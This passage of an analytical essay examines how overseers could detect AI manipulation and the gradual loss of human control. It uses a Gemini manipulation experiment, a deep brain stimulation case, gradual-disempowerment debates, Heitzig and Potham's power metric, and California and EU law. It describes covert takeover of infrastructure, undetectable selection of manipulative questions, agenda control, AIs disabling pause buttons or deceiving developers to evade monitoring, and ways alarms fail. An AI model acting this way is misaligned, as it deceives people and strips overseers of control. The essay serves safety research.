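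Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure both sides. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In nine experiments at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. A second talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of steering them towards one option and instructions not to deceive them. A third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but with instructions to use manipulative techniques.

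In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies to the third group contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false promises, compared with 8.8% for the second group. But the extra manipulation did not make the model significantly more effective. On three of the four measures of changed beliefs and behaviour, both versions of the model did better than the cards, and neither did better than the other.

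The results differed for other topics. With investments, instructing the model to manipulate helped it strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but not reverse opposing ones. With supplements, the instruction did help it reverse people's preferences. Participants changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it disparaged other people. These last two findings are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

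Overseers therefore need to measure manipulative techniques and changes in people's views separately. If they counted only the techniques, they would underestimate how much the second group's model had changed people's views. If they measured only the changes, they could not tell which model had manipulated anyone. The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting effects, because participants gave their final opinions soon after the conversation.

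### A far more capable manipulator

Unlike a panel of raters, randomized experiments can reveal influence even when nobody understands how it works. If overseers showed the paperclip advert to a random half of a large group, they could find out that it works, but only after five years and only if they thought to ask about paperclips. And if the marketer had chosen the advert to suit one particular viewer, it might not affect anyone else, so the group's average would hardly change.

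Present results are also a poor guide to what a stronger AI could do. Akbulut and colleagues found that success on one topic did not predict success on another, and that results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If findings about investments do not carry over to supplements, we should not expect them to carry over to an AI that understands people far better than Gemini 3 Pro does. Hackenburg and colleagues expect training and instructions to matter more than model size for current and near-future models, but this does not set an upper limit on how persuasive AI could become.

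The most serious gap is that raters have mainly learned to recognise crude influence. In the severe conversations with Claude, the text contains warning signs, such as a confident diagnosis of a stranger or a script for every message. A far more capable AI could leave these out, ask only gentle questions, state only true facts, and remind the user that the decision is theirs. By the standards of the Claude study, a conversation in which an assistant asks questions that help someone clarify their values has no potential for distortion.

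Suppose, though, that the AI had compared a million possible questions and picked the five that would lead this user to its target conclusion. Raters could read the whole conversation and miss this, because the evidence would be in the AI's calculations, not the transcript. As with the paperclip advert, a narrow reporter would not have to reveal how the AI chose the questions.

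## Changed minds: a Parkinson's patient with a brain stimulator

The paperclip advert is dangerous because nobody can see what it does to the viewer, but with a brain implant, the cause of a changed mind can be obvious. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a patient whose state of mind depended on the settings of a device they controlled. They knew what was influencing him and when, but they still had to choose between what he said in one state and what he said in the other.

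### The nursing home or the psychiatric ward

The man was 62 and had advanced Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow, stiff and shaky. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. In *deep brain stimulation*, a device under the skin of the chest sends a current through such electrodes. This can relieve Parkinson's symptoms, although nobody knows exactly how. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that stimulation inhibits the neurons around the electrode, much as damage would, but only while the current is on.

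The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). With the stimulator on, the man could move fairly well and look after himself, but he was manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms grew so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) write in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that such a setting had once existed, but that the range between too little current and too much disappeared as the disease progressed.

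That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, mobile but manic. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, and he chose the ward. He went there under a legal commitment, which normally keeps people in hospital whether they agree or not, but in his case carried out his own wishes.

The doctors accepted his answer because they judged that, with the stimulator off, he was competent to decide about his treatment. Patients usually count as competent if they can handle the decision, even if they choose badly. In England and Wales, for example, patients must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Leentjens and colleagues add that a doctor should follow a competent patient's will even when it goes against the doctor's own advice.

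Although the man was competent to decide, his condition may have influenced his choice. His untreated symptoms kept him in bed when he made it, and someone in that condition may care more about escaping it than they would at another time. This hardly makes his choice irrational, since he had lived both with and without stimulation and knew what he was trying to escape. But the doctors could not have asked him at a time when neither the illness nor the stimulator was affecting him.

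A perfect reporter could have told the doctors little that mattered. They already knew the device's settings, how the man behaved at each one and what he wanted when his mind was clear. They did not know how the current produced mania, but an account of every neuron would only have explained why the two states differed, without showing which state's preferences were really his own. The competence test gave them a defensible way to choose, which is a legal necessity, but a rule about whose signature counts does not settle that question.

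### How often does stimulation change people?

One patient is poor evidence of what usually happens. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that ethicists' claims went far beyond the data. Their review of more than 1,535 articles found very few first-hand studies of whether stimulation changes a patient's personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity or self. Yet a growing number of theoretical papers suggested that it did, many of them citing single cases. Gilbert and his colleagues worried that such papers might frighten patients away from a useful treatment.

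The article drew enough replies to fill a special issue of a journal. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) summarised and answered them in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*. Bluhm and Cabrera thought the search terms were too narrow, and pointed out that randomised trials are bad at detecting rare side effects. Snoek and colleagues complained that the review had lumped six different concepts together, and argued that even a small risk of such changes matters.

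Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubted that the trials Gilbert's team wanted could show whether stimulation directly changes personality. They suggested comparing the same patient under different conditions. The Dutch doctors had in effect done this, and the man's mood changed with the settings. That is good evidence that the current caused his mania, but it doesn't establish how common such cases are.

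Two of the replies reported new interviews. Mosley and colleagues described ten people with Parkinson's who developed psychiatric or behavioural symptoms after surgery, three of whom had no psychiatric history. The symptoms eased when doctors adjusted the current or moved the electrode. Some patients felt that the stimulation had overridden their will, but none thought it had given them a new identity. Patients and caregivers also described the return of a younger, more outgoing self that the disease had taken away. Thomson and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians. Those who treated movement disorders had seen personality changes after surgery, mostly temporary and easy to deal with, while those who treated psychiatric conditions did not report any.

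The figures for mania are a little firmer. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that 4% of patients develop hypomania, a milder form of mania, after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Doctors can relieve it by reducing the current or delivering it from a different point on the electrode, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review. The Dutch patient, for whom no adjustment worked, therefore seems to be a rare case even among the few patients who develop these symptoms.

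Nobody has a comparable figure for personality change in general. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family caregivers reported changes such as impulsiveness, irritability or becoming more withdrawn. Some disappeared within months and others lasted. Researchers don't agree on what personality is, as the review *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes, so two teams could count the same patients differently. Psychiatric patients are especially hard to classify. *Becoming more oneself?*, which draws on the experiences of 18 people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses the difficulty of saying what counts as a personality change in someone whose disorder already affects how they think and feel.

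Parkinson's and the drugs used to treat it can also change mood, personality and thinking, as Kubu and colleagues stress in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. In their studies, patients and caregivers attributed more negative changes to the disease than to the stimulation. Switching off the device therefore brings back someone whom Parkinson's may have been changing for years, rather than the person who existed before the disease.

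### Whose preference is it?

On the traditional view, a preference is authentic if it comes mainly from a person's own reasons and goals rather than from outside influences. By that standard, the man's unstimulated state seems more authentic, because a machine produced the stimulated one. But it was in his unstimulated state that he chose to spend most of his life stimulated, and so mostly without his authentic judgment. The philosopher Walter Glannon called this a paradox, because an autonomous decision removes the ability to make further autonomous decisions.

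Felicitas Kraemer suggested another reading, that the man may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation, because there is no testimony from the patient about how either state felt. He may simply have wanted to walk. Still, Kraemer's reading can't be ruled out on principle. Meier and D’Sa point out that an implant can become part of someone's identity over time, so the preferences that person expresses under stimulation may sometimes be the authentic ones.

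Another approach is to count a changed preference only if the person approved of the change beforehand. The Dutch case looks easiest on this view, because the man knew what the current did to him and agreed to it while his mind was clear. But his choice was unusual because he gave advance permission for mania. Some people with bipolar disorder do the opposite and write self-binding directives, which tell doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time.

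People who have been manic disagree about how much authority an earlier self should have. In a British survey, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, one person who rejected such directives wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Richter thinks that if patients' personalities change but they can still decide for themselves, removing the device would be too intrusive, even if they had asked for this before the operation.

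The later self could decide instead. Leentjens and colleagues come close to this view. They write that the ethical question is whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating, because ordinary life also forces people to revise their idea of who they are, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner. The published accounts do not record what the Dutch patient thought of his decision once he was manic again. If he was delighted, the current may have produced the delight, just as the conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' example made Bob want more of them. If he begged to leave the ward, his doctors would have had to decide whether his protest, made when they considered him incompetent, could cancel a decision he had made when competent.

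The doctors avoid most of this because the man passed the competence test in only one state. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient, Ruth, who passes it in both. Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that attempts to remove it. She understands everything whether the device is on or off, but when it is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems too risky. When it is off, she feels able to face that operation.

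They propose five ways to proceed. Suppose Ruth's device is normally on, and she first sees the surgeons with it on and then with it off:

| Rule | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Follow the state she is usually in | Simple operation |
| Follow her latest decision | Harder operation |
| Follow her earliest decision | Simple operation |
| Show her in each state the reasons she gave in the other | Depends on whether she comes to agree with herself |
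| Change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states | A third plan, if the surgeons can find one |

If the surgeons saw her in the opposite order, the second and third results would swap. The fourth rule looks fairest, but Ruth must read the other state's reasons with the device either on or off, so, as Meier and D'Sa put it, she has no neutral first-person viewpoint from which to compare them. She may not notice the current's effects, because people tend to fit them into a coherent story about why they decided as they did. Meier and D'Sa do not pick a winner, because that would require first choosing a theory of the self.

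ARC's delegation scheme avoids part of the problem, because the state someone wants to live in need not be the state they trust to make decisions. The Dutch patient could choose to live with the stimulator on and still not want his manic self to manage his money. He could delegate to whoever he thought would decide more wisely, including himself with the device off. His doctors could also consult that self again by switching the device off, since its effects usually wear off within a few hours. But Meier and D'Sa warn that some effects may become permanent after a long period of stimulation, and then his doctors could no longer consult his unstimulated self. The scheme is less helpful for Ruth, since each of her states might delegate to itself.

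### Why Bob said "7" and why he said "Paris"

ARC gives an example in which the device is more secret than a brain stimulator. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain, which she doesn't know about, have altered the electrical field around a neuron. ARC would still accept "randomness" as the reason for his answer.

That is not too generous, because Alice never had a more detailed explanation that could turn out to be false. In an ordinary brain, Bob's number would also depend on details of his neurons' chemistry that she doesn't understand. Christiano and colleagues treat the machines as one more detail of this kind.

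Next, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time she can explain his answer by saying that he knows it and is inclined to give it honestly. Her explanation refers to a real process, the one by which Bob recalls and reports facts, even though neither of them could describe how it works. Now suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce it. Bob still says "Paris", but the reporter would be unambiguously wrong to say that he gave that answer because he learned it in school. As with the swapped chair, the reporter does not have to describe what really happened.

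So the difference is that both cases involve machines, but only in the second have the machines replaced something a human explanation depends on. ARC wants to distinguish ordinary people from people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers, though it would not ask the AI to report machines that could influence someone's neurons but "just aren't doing much right now".

This could give false reassurance. A machine could leave all of Bob's knowledge alone and influence only the choices that he and everyone else attribute to chance or mood, such as which of two equally good jobs he takes or which friend he calls on a free evening. "Randomness" might be an acceptable answer every time, even if the machine steered his life for twenty years. ARC classes this as subtle manipulation and hopes its averaging method will deal with it.

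Ruth falls between the two examples. If someone asks why she refused the harder operation, "because she weighed the risks and found them too great" is not false in the way that "he learned it in school" is. She did weigh the risks, but the current made them look worse. An overseer told only that she weighed them and found them too great would have no reason to worry, and ARC's standard probably would not count the omission as a failure. Asking about causes gives a clear answer when a machine replaces a person's reasoning, but a less clear one when it only biases that reasoning.

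### An abnormal cause that the patient wanted

The Dutch patient's stimulator is as abnormal a cause as the machine that says "Paris". He gets out of bed because a battery-powered device is acting on his brain. But nobody hid it from him, its effects were obvious, and he asked his doctors to leave it on. A detector that flagged everyone whose movement or speech had an abnormal cause would flag him, along with every patient whose stimulator works perfectly.

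For most of those patients, the alarm would clearly be false. They can walk again, their judgment is intact, and they are glad of the treatment. The man on the ward is a harder test of the warning rule because his situation is unclear. A device has taken away his judgment, but he asked for this while he still had it, and people who know all this can still disagree about whether he is in control of his life.

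In the nursing home, the usual safety questions would have clear and reassuring answers. He would be alive and clear-headed, with no current disturbing his mind. An AI that applied the warning rule would therefore send him there, even though he had decided against it while competent. The rule would raise a false alarm about the ward. It would also give false reassurance about the nursing home, unless the overseer thought to ask whether he had agreed to live there.

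ARC could reply, as in the case of Jahi McMath, that something had already gone wrong. The man did have a severe and worsening disease, but he would have had it in the nursing home too, so it isn't a reason to prefer one place to the other. Counting each unclear case as a loss worked for patients like McMath, but it doesn't work here. If the overseer counts the man on the ward as lost, the nursing home will always rank as better, whatever he wants.

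It would help to ask how the unclear situation came about. Did the person agree to the change when nobody doubted his competence? Did he know what it would do to him? Can someone still bring back the state in which he agreed and ask him again? As far as the published accounts show, the answers are all "yes" for the Dutch patient, while the first is "no" for Bob because his machines are secret. The patient's "yes" answers give an overseer a good reason to respect his choice without knowing which state is the real man.

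These three questions are less reliable when somebody else controls the settings for their own purposes. Leentjens and colleagues note that patients depend largely on their doctor to adjust a stimulator, whereas they can stop taking a pill whenever they like. Suppose an AI adjusted the stimulators of a million patients. All of them had agreed to the implant, understood that it might affect their mood and could ask for it to be switched off. If the AI made them all slightly more trusting, few would ask for that. The answers to all three questions would still be "yes", even though the patients had agreed to the implant only as a treatment for Parkinson's.

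## In control: the gradual loss of human influence

If an AI made patients slightly more trusting, they might start leaving it decisions they used to make themselves. That would matter for ARC's argument even if they stayed healthy and clear-headed. Deferral works only if people's conclusions keep affecting what happens, so people have to remain in control.

Sometimes it is hard to find out who is in control even though the question has a definite answer. Suppose an AI secretly breaks into the computers that run a country's army, banks and power grid. It carries out the government's orders when they suit it, and otherwise blocks them and makes the failure look like an accident. The ministers wrongly believe they are governing. The AI's plans depend on which orders it will block, so its calculations have to include that information. This is an ordinary ELK problem, and a working reporter would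 reveal the takeover.

Now suppose the ministers of another country publicly hand over their work to an AI, one task at a time. It first drafts the budget, because it makes fewer mistakes than the treasury's staff. Later it drafts the laws, and eventually it picks the judges. After fifty years, the ministers still sign everything, but nobody in the government could write a budget or explain most of the laws in force. Nobody has seized power, and two people who knew every detail of those fifty years could still disagree about whether the ministers were in control.

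### How people might give control away

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such a handover could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its future, even if no AI tried to take power. They call this *gradual disempowerment*. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI can do the work better, that reason disappears, and competition penalises anyone who keeps people involved.

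In the economy, competition on cost pushes companies to replace people with robots and AI. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical company that makes hammers. Robots make the hammers far faster than its workers do, and AI agents run the business side. A competitor that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have to charge more and would lose customers. Each replacement makes sense for the company, much as each farmer had good reason to sell land to the AI-run firms. But once companies no longer need their workers, those workers gain nothing by going on strike.

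Governments have had practical reasons to keep citizens content, because citizens pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. A government that taxed AI-run companies and left its administration to AI would have fewer such reasons. Politicians might still pass laws, but an AI would advise them on which to pass, draft the text and interpret existing law for them.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. A way of life that left people unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out along with its followers. If AI does the work and produces most of the news, music and conversation, an idea can spread widely while harming everyone who believes it.

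These changes reinforce one another. Suppose voters demand a law that reserves some jobs for people. The companies that would lose money can pay for AI-written campaigns against it, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to listen to them. Voters who grew up with AI-made culture may also care less about the issue. People normally use politics to restrain companies, but here their political influence weakens along with their economic influence.

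*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a feedback loop inside government. Bursts of public outrage make human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. People keep their votes and formal authority but lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's decisions, which makes further delegation look even more sensible.

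Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how people might lose influence over decisions. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways this can happen. Organisations can automate people out of a decision, or let AIs join the group that makes it. An AI without a vote can also control the agenda by determining which options people see. Suppose it reduces 100 possible budgets to three. The ministers may reject its favourite half the time and still never see the other 97. The answer to "Did the ministers make the final choice?" is then clearly "yes", but it is falsely reassuring.

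### Would people let it happen?

Critics accept much of this but doubt that it would leave everyone powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post, points out that people would still own things. If AI did all the work and owned nothing, all income would go to human owners, who could have AIs invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. A few owners might end up with nearly everything, but power would then be concentrated among people rather than lost by all of them. The post's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

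Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that continues to enforce them. Nominal ownership may also mean little. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from bodies that collected money for medieval kings, but the king now has little say over what it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like a series of open takeovers, after which the remaining kings gave in.

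The critics and Kulveit also disagree about how much control leaders have. In their post, the critics ask why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power, when they could ask a truthful AI what was coming and agree to stop it. Kulveit thinks that such people often serve their institutions more than they direct them. If a government's AIs are loyal to the state as a whole, its leaders may only rubber-stamp what the AIs do, while if the AIs are loyal to one president, the country has become a personal dictatorship.

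Defenders of the thesis also appeal to competition. Suppose two teams of people and AIs are rivals. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be the first, whose people may have lost control. The weak point is the assumption that only one team survives. Rivals can often coexist or make agreements, and then the condition puts the second team at a disadvantage but does not destroy it.

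Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological criticism that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People organise, resist and quarrel, and they respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Customers can similarly ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. A society that expects to lose control may therefore rebel long before it does, which makes a smooth decline over many decades less likely. But this argument depends on people noticing the decline and on their resistance still being effective when nobody needs their labour.

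Some critics reject the premise that humans have been in control. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when they ever were. People could still vote out a government or close a factory, even though nobody chose the course of the industrial revolution as a whole. They could lose those powers.

A further argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people are often selfish and incompetent, so it might be a grave mistake to keep decisions from an aligned AI that would decide better. This argument matters most for the warning rule. Another argument in the post is that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond. Handing some decisions to AI may therefore be an improvement, and people could correct bad handovers as they went along, provided they could tell when to start.

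### One point a year

Suppose officials list 100 major decisions, such as who commands the army and how hospitals allocate treatment. A decision counts as reversible if people could overturn it within five years without causing a disaster. At the start, 90 of the 100 are reversible, and the number falls by one each year.

| Year | Decisions people could reverse | Fall since the previous year | Fall since year 0 |
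|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 20 | 70% | 1 point | 20 points |
| 40 | 50% | 1 point | 40 points |
| 80 | 10% | 1 point | 80 points |

An overseer who raises an alarm whenever the share drops by more than five points in a year will never raise one. Comparing over a longer period may not help. If the share falls by d points a year, the drop over k years is always k × d, so a three-year comparison gives three points in both year 10 and year 80. An alarm set at half a point a year would go off every year from the first, so it could not show when the loss had become serious. Measuring the fall as a percentage of the previous year's share does not help much either, because that percentage first exceeds 5% in year 72, when the share drops from 19% to 18%.

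If the overseer compares every year with year 0 instead, the difference after t years is t × d, which keeps growing. An alarm set at 20 points goes off in year 20, when people can still reverse 70 of the 100 decisions.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a fixed starting point of this kind for one person who takes advice from an AI. Its index is how well the person could originally have achieved their goals alone, minus how well they now achieve those same goals. Someone who would have had an 80% chance of success alone and now has a 50% chance scores 0.3. The analysis leaves out any changes the AI makes to the goals themselves, so it does not cover people who come to like having fewer decisions to make.

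Fixing a starting point doesn't settle how much loss of influence should cause alarm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, acknowledges that assessing it involves judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. By year 20, people might have lost control of the timetables of 20 railways, or of elections, the courts and the police. If every decision counts equally, the share is 70% in both cases, and an official who gave elections more weight would be making a value judgment.

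But part of the choice is factual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. Suppose people need at least 40 of the decisions on the list, including control of the electricity supply, to win back the others. An AI might know this, and an alarm that goes off below 40% is too late whatever anybody values. How far above 40% to set the alarm does depend on values. At 80%, people would give up useful help early to be safe, while at 45% they would accept a serious risk in exchange for 35 more years of that help.

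The choice of year 0 has similar problems. An alarm that counts every departure from the original arrangements also counts changes people were right to make, such as handing over the railways because trains used to crash. Resetting the starting point after each good change avoids these false alarms, but resetting it every year means going back to comparing each year with the last.

### Where does "clearly in control" end?

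The warning rule also needs a threshold, because it tells people to stop as soon as it is unclear whether they are in control. Suppose everyone agrees that people are clearly in control when they make 90% of decisions and that the matter is unclear at 50%. The rule should take effect somewhere in between. But if people were clearly in control last year at 76%, it is hard to believe that losing one decision out of 100 has made the matter unclear this year. So no one announces that control has become unclear, for the same reason that no one announced that it had been lost.

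This is higher-order vagueness, and adding another level to the rule doesn't remove it. People could agree to stop giving up decisions when it becomes unclear whether humans are still clearly in control, but losing any one decision would not seem to bring them to that point either.

They could instead choose a cut-off in advance, such as 80%, and admit that they chose it. That solves the logical problem but leaves a political one. When the share falls to 79% in year 11, the AI's next proposal may be excellent and the difference from 80% will look trivial, so people will be tempted to lower the cut-off by a point. They will have the same reason to lower it again the next year. They could make the cut-off impossible to change, but that would take a decision away from the later, wiser people whom deferral is supposed to leave in control. A compromise would allow a change only after a public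 vote in which voters were shown the comparison with year 0.

A reporter that met ARC's standard would not solve this problem, because the standard allows any answer in a borderline case. If it is unclear whether people are in control between 65% and 25%, the reporter could keep answering "yes" for 40 years without making a mistake, and switch to "no" after most of the loss had happened.

Asking about causes does not help much either. If someone asks why a law took effect, "because the minister signed it" is as true in year 60 as in year 0. Every handover also has an ordinary explanation, that the AI did the job better. In the SmartVault, an abnormal cause revealed the theft, but here all the causes are normal. A more useful question is what would have happened if the minister had refused to sign. In year 0 the law would have failed, but in year 60 an AI might have found another minister,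 or the hospitals might have run out of money within a week.

Boudreaux recommends watching trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. These questions have clear answers, but the answers need interpretation. People who accept 99% of recommendations may be relying on an excellent adviser or may have stopped reading the recommendations. Overseers could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

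### Attempts to make "in control" exact

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a *corrigible* AI as one that would leave its user in control. It would help the user find out whether they had built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour, and acquire resources while remaining "in effective control of them". It would also help ensure that later AI systems did the same.

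Christiano thinks that small errors in such an AI would tend to shrink. An AI that knew its user's preferences only roughly would still know that the user wanted it to understand them better, so it would try to improve and build successors that did the same. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. If he is right, people can treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight deviation, and the series that loses a point a year never starts.

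But an AI corrects only what it has reason to think its user would object to. Christiano's agent follows its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct the agent. In the public handover, the ministers want each task to go to the AI. A corrigible AI would warn them about the trend if they wanted to know, but it is unclear whether it should insist on telling them if they preferred not to hear.

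The description also uses the phrase "effective control" without defining it. Christiano did not expect anyone to specify corrigibility in a simple form that an algorithm could use, and he thought there was about an even chance that a clean concept exists and would play an important role. He hoped an AI could learn the idea from human supervision, just as it can learn that people don't want to be misled.

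Christiano's description fits one user better than a whole society. Commenters on *Corrigibility* discussed an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. Neither party can have the power to correct the AI, because a party with that power could escape the treaty. A court might have that power, but then somebody has to decide who controls the court.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees. One group may have it while another does not, and people may lose it over small matters while keeping it over large ones. The question "Are people in control?" is therefore partly ambiguous. An overseer can remove the ambiguity by specifying which people and which goals, but "reliably" remains vague. Chin and colleagues also point out that people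 can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the systems they depend on.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and turn power into a number that an AI could try to increase. They treat a goal as a set of outcomes that a person might want to bring about. V(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g when trying to, given what the AI and other people are likely to do and the person's own limitations. The person's power W, measured in bits, is:

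```
W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ      (the sum covers every possible goal g)
```

The exponent ζ (the Greek letter zeta) determines how much certainty counts. If a person can bring about either of two outcomes for sure, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the person has one bit of power. If the person can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin has two outcomes of its own, then there are four possible goals, each with a probability of one half. The exponent makes no difference to the sure choice, but it does to the others:

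| Situation | Power if ζ = 1 | Power if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A sure choice between two outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A sure choice among eight outcomes | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Eight goals, each with a 50% chance of success | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham choose an exponent ζ above 1 because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty. This is reasonable, but it affects what counts as a loss of control. Suppose a person has eight options that are certain to work, these become eight options that work half the time, and an overseer has set an alarm at 1.5 bits. The alarm goes off if ζ is 2 but not if ζ is 1, although the person's situation is the same.

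The list of goals matters even more. The AI does not try to guess what people want, which protects them from its mistakes about their values but also makes trivial goals count as much as important ones. Someone who can choose among 1,000 holidays but has no say in government has about 10 bits of power, while someone whose only choice is whether AI should go on running the country has one bit.

An AI that serves many people also needs a way to combine their scores. If X is the sum inside the logarithm, Heitzig and Potham add up 1/X for everyone and have the AI keep the total low. If two people each have a single yes-or-no choice, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses that choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other gains. Heitzig and Potham chose this formula to protect a person's last choice. With three people, the protection can fail.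 Their total starts at 1.5, but if one loses their choice and the other two go from two options to eight, it falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the AI would count as an improvement.

In a simulation, Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a person in a small grid where a locked door blocked the person's way. Nobody told the robot where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This was the helpful behaviour they hoped for, but the simulation had only one person and did not test what happens when people hand over governments to AI.

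Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped people achieve more of their goals. It would often disable a button that would destroy it, because people could achieve less without its help. If it considered itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button too. So an AI that maximises a measure of human power could remove people's means of stopping it. Heitzig and Potham have the AI maximise the measure only loosely, to limit the harm if the measure omits something important, and they call for independent testing of the approach.

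The measure also counts what people can achieve with the AI's help. A population that could not grow its own food would score very highly as long as an obedient AI fed it, so its score could rise throughout a gradual handover. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting this by making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it, though someone still has to choose how large a chance it should assume.

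### Loss of control in law

Lawmakers have needed wording that companies can follow. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks behind it but does not define control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including "loss of control of a foundation model". According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

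The law also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks in advance. These include the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control and thereby contributes to harm above a set threshold. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives this threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It mentions possible sources such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Providers must always assess this risk, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation,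 according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Suppose AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken a company's safety monitoring, and the company that ran them could not fully explain why. Under the European wording, this would be a possible sign of lost control, but California's loss-of-control clause would apply only if the agents' actions had killed or injured someone.

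Both texts are about control of a model, while gradual disempowerment is about control of a society. In the country whose ministers hand over their work in public, every model might follow its instructions perfectly and injure no one, so there would be no incident to report in California. The European wording comes closer to covering this case because it includes the word "reliably". The ministers might have a switch that always turns off the AI running the hospitals, but no minister would dare to use it because thousands of patients would die before anyone learned to run the hospitals again.
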